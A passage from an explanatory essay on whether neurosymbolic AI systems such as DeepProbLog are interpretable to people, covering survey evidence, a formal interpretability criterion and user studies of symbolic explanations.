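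In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet warn that a plausible explanation may not match the computation, and that a well-formed proof can still support a wrong conclusion. They therefore don't count explanations in ordinary language as evidence unless a symbolic procedure can run or check them.

They also label the support for each claim in the papers they review. Adding up the labels in two of their tables shows a large difference between claims about performance and claims about understandability:

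| Support for the claim | Performance | Understandability |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment measured it | 127 | 41 |
| A formal result | 8 | 6 |
| The paper only asserts it | 5 | 29 |
| The paper doesn't evaluate it | 0 | 7 |

Experiments support about nine in ten performance claims but only about half of the claims about understandability. Some papers count more than once in these figures, and an experiment on understandability need not involve people. The main papers on DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks appear in the performance table but not in the understandability table.

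### A formal test of interpretability

The surveys rely on their authors' judgement of what a person can read. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* instead proposes a mathematical criterion, an earlier version of the prediction test described at the start. A model m is interpretable to a user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Here τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and h is the user's own way of reaching an answer.

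By this definition, a model is partly interpretable if the two sides agree on only some inputs. Any function can qualify in principle, given the right user and translation, but there are usually far too many inputs to check every one.

The paper proves that a shorter check is possible if and only if a smaller set of concepts contains everything the label depends on and each concept keeps its meaning when translated. Leakage violates the first condition, and reasoning shortcuts violate the second. Even with perfect concepts, the table can be long, with 100 rows for two digits and a million for two three-digit numbers.

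People who can add don't need the table, since they already know a rule that gives the same answers. They lose this advantage when the network is uncertain. Suppose the network gives each of two images a 0.4 probability of being 0, and 0.3 each of being 1 or 2. A person who reads off the likeliest digits, 0 and 0, will expect the answer 0. But a sum of 0 has a probability of 0.16, while the three ways to make 2 have a total probability of 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.33, so the program answers 2.

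A person can understand the rule and see every predicate value, but still predict the wrong answer. Picking the most likely value for each digit before adding would make the system easier to predict, but it would discard the uncertainty that DeepProbLog is designed to use.

### Experiments with people

No published experiment appears to have had people use explanations from DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks to predict, debug or correct a model. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (2023) recasts ProbLog's reasoning as a set of arguments, partly to allow new kinds of explanation, but leaves the effect of those explanations on users' trust to future work. Experiments on other systems provide indirect evidence.

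The closest study is *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026). It used answer set programming, a relative of the logic programming behind DeepProbLog, to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. One rule was that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

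For each kind of organism, participants saw two positive examples with explanations. They then classified six new ones, half of them positive, without any explanation. Saribatur and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of four groups:

- The first group saw the full proof.
- The second saw a version that merged details with the same effect, such as "water or mud" in place of "water".
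- The third saw a version without the details that made no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them.
- The fourth saw explanations with both changes.

People who saw merged details classified the new cases more accurately than those who saw full proofs (p = 0.009), as did people who saw proofs with some details merged and others removed (p = 0.016). Removing details alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both changes also answered faster than the full-proof and merged-only groups. Confidence and ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, so users' ratings of an explanation's usefulness may not show how well they can apply it.

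Merging details resembles the grouping of proofs in the 999 example, so the result supports summaries of that kind over full traces. But the evidence is modest. The paper reports 99 participants, but its four groups, of 15 to 44 people each, add up to 97. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show how much any of the explanations helped compared with having none. The participants worked from tables of correct attributes, with no neural network, no probabilities and no mistakes to find.

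Removing details from an explanation is also risky, because details that make no difference in the cases considered may matter in others. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian who is moving towards the road, and every pedestrian in a set of test scenes is moving. An explanation for those scenes could omit "moving". An engineer who learned the rule from that explanation would wrongly expect the car to stop for a pedestrian who is standing still.

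Other studies suggest that people find rules relatively easy to understand, with some exceptions. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) cites a study of text classifiers in which explanations based on rules or keywords were easier to understand than those based on similar training examples. Some users did not understand why the absence of a word could make a model more certain. Saribatur and colleagues found a similar difficulty, with 82 per cent accuracy on positive cases and 70 per cent on negative ones. This could matter for the driving rule, because the reason to drive on is the absence of both a pedestrian and a red light.

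The survey also reports that showing people a model's inner workings improved their understanding further but took more mental effort, which could make them doubt whether they had understood the model. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) explains a planning system's choices in terms of named concepts, and its participants still preferred explanations that included the relevant part of the model to simpler ones that left it out.

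There is less evidence on whether people can correct a model through symbolic explanations. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes work by Stammer and others on classifiers that reach correct answers through irrelevant cues. Feedback on which pixels mattered could fail to fix these classifiers, but feedback given as logical statements about objects and their relations solved the problem. This shows that a model can learn from such corrections, but not whether ordinary users can find the fault and write the right statement. Koh and colleagues also left this question open, because they simulated an expert's corrections by inserting the true concept values.

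Mättas and colleagues recommend testing explanations with users on at least one practical task, such as finding errors, correcting them or judging when to trust the system. For DeepProbLog, such a test could compare people who see only the predicate values with others who also see the program, the best proof or a grouped summary. Some cases would need to include wrong predicate values, because a proof that helps people understand correct decisions might also lead them to accept incorrect ones.

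### What it would take to inspect the concept extractor

A person can follow every rule and still not know how the network recognises a 4. Reading its thousands of parameters one by one wouldn't show what they do together.

The formal test doesn't help either, because nobody can check every possible image. A shorter check of the digit network would need a second list of lower-level concepts, such as "closed loop" or "vertical stroke", and someone would then have to check what those concepts mean.

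Engineers can compare the network's outputs with labelled images, and they can also edit images to test what it responds to. If they remove only the pedestrian from a street scene, the output for "pedestrian" should fall and the output for "red light" should stay the same. Paul and colleagues can also find pixels that guarantee a particular output, but only for networks small enough for a program to verify.

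None of these methods shows how the network calculates its output. To find out, Marra and colleagues suggest tracing the network's internal connections or training a replacement model that is easier to study. A replacement can produce the same outputs through a different calculation, so engineers would also have to check that changing a part of it has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the original.
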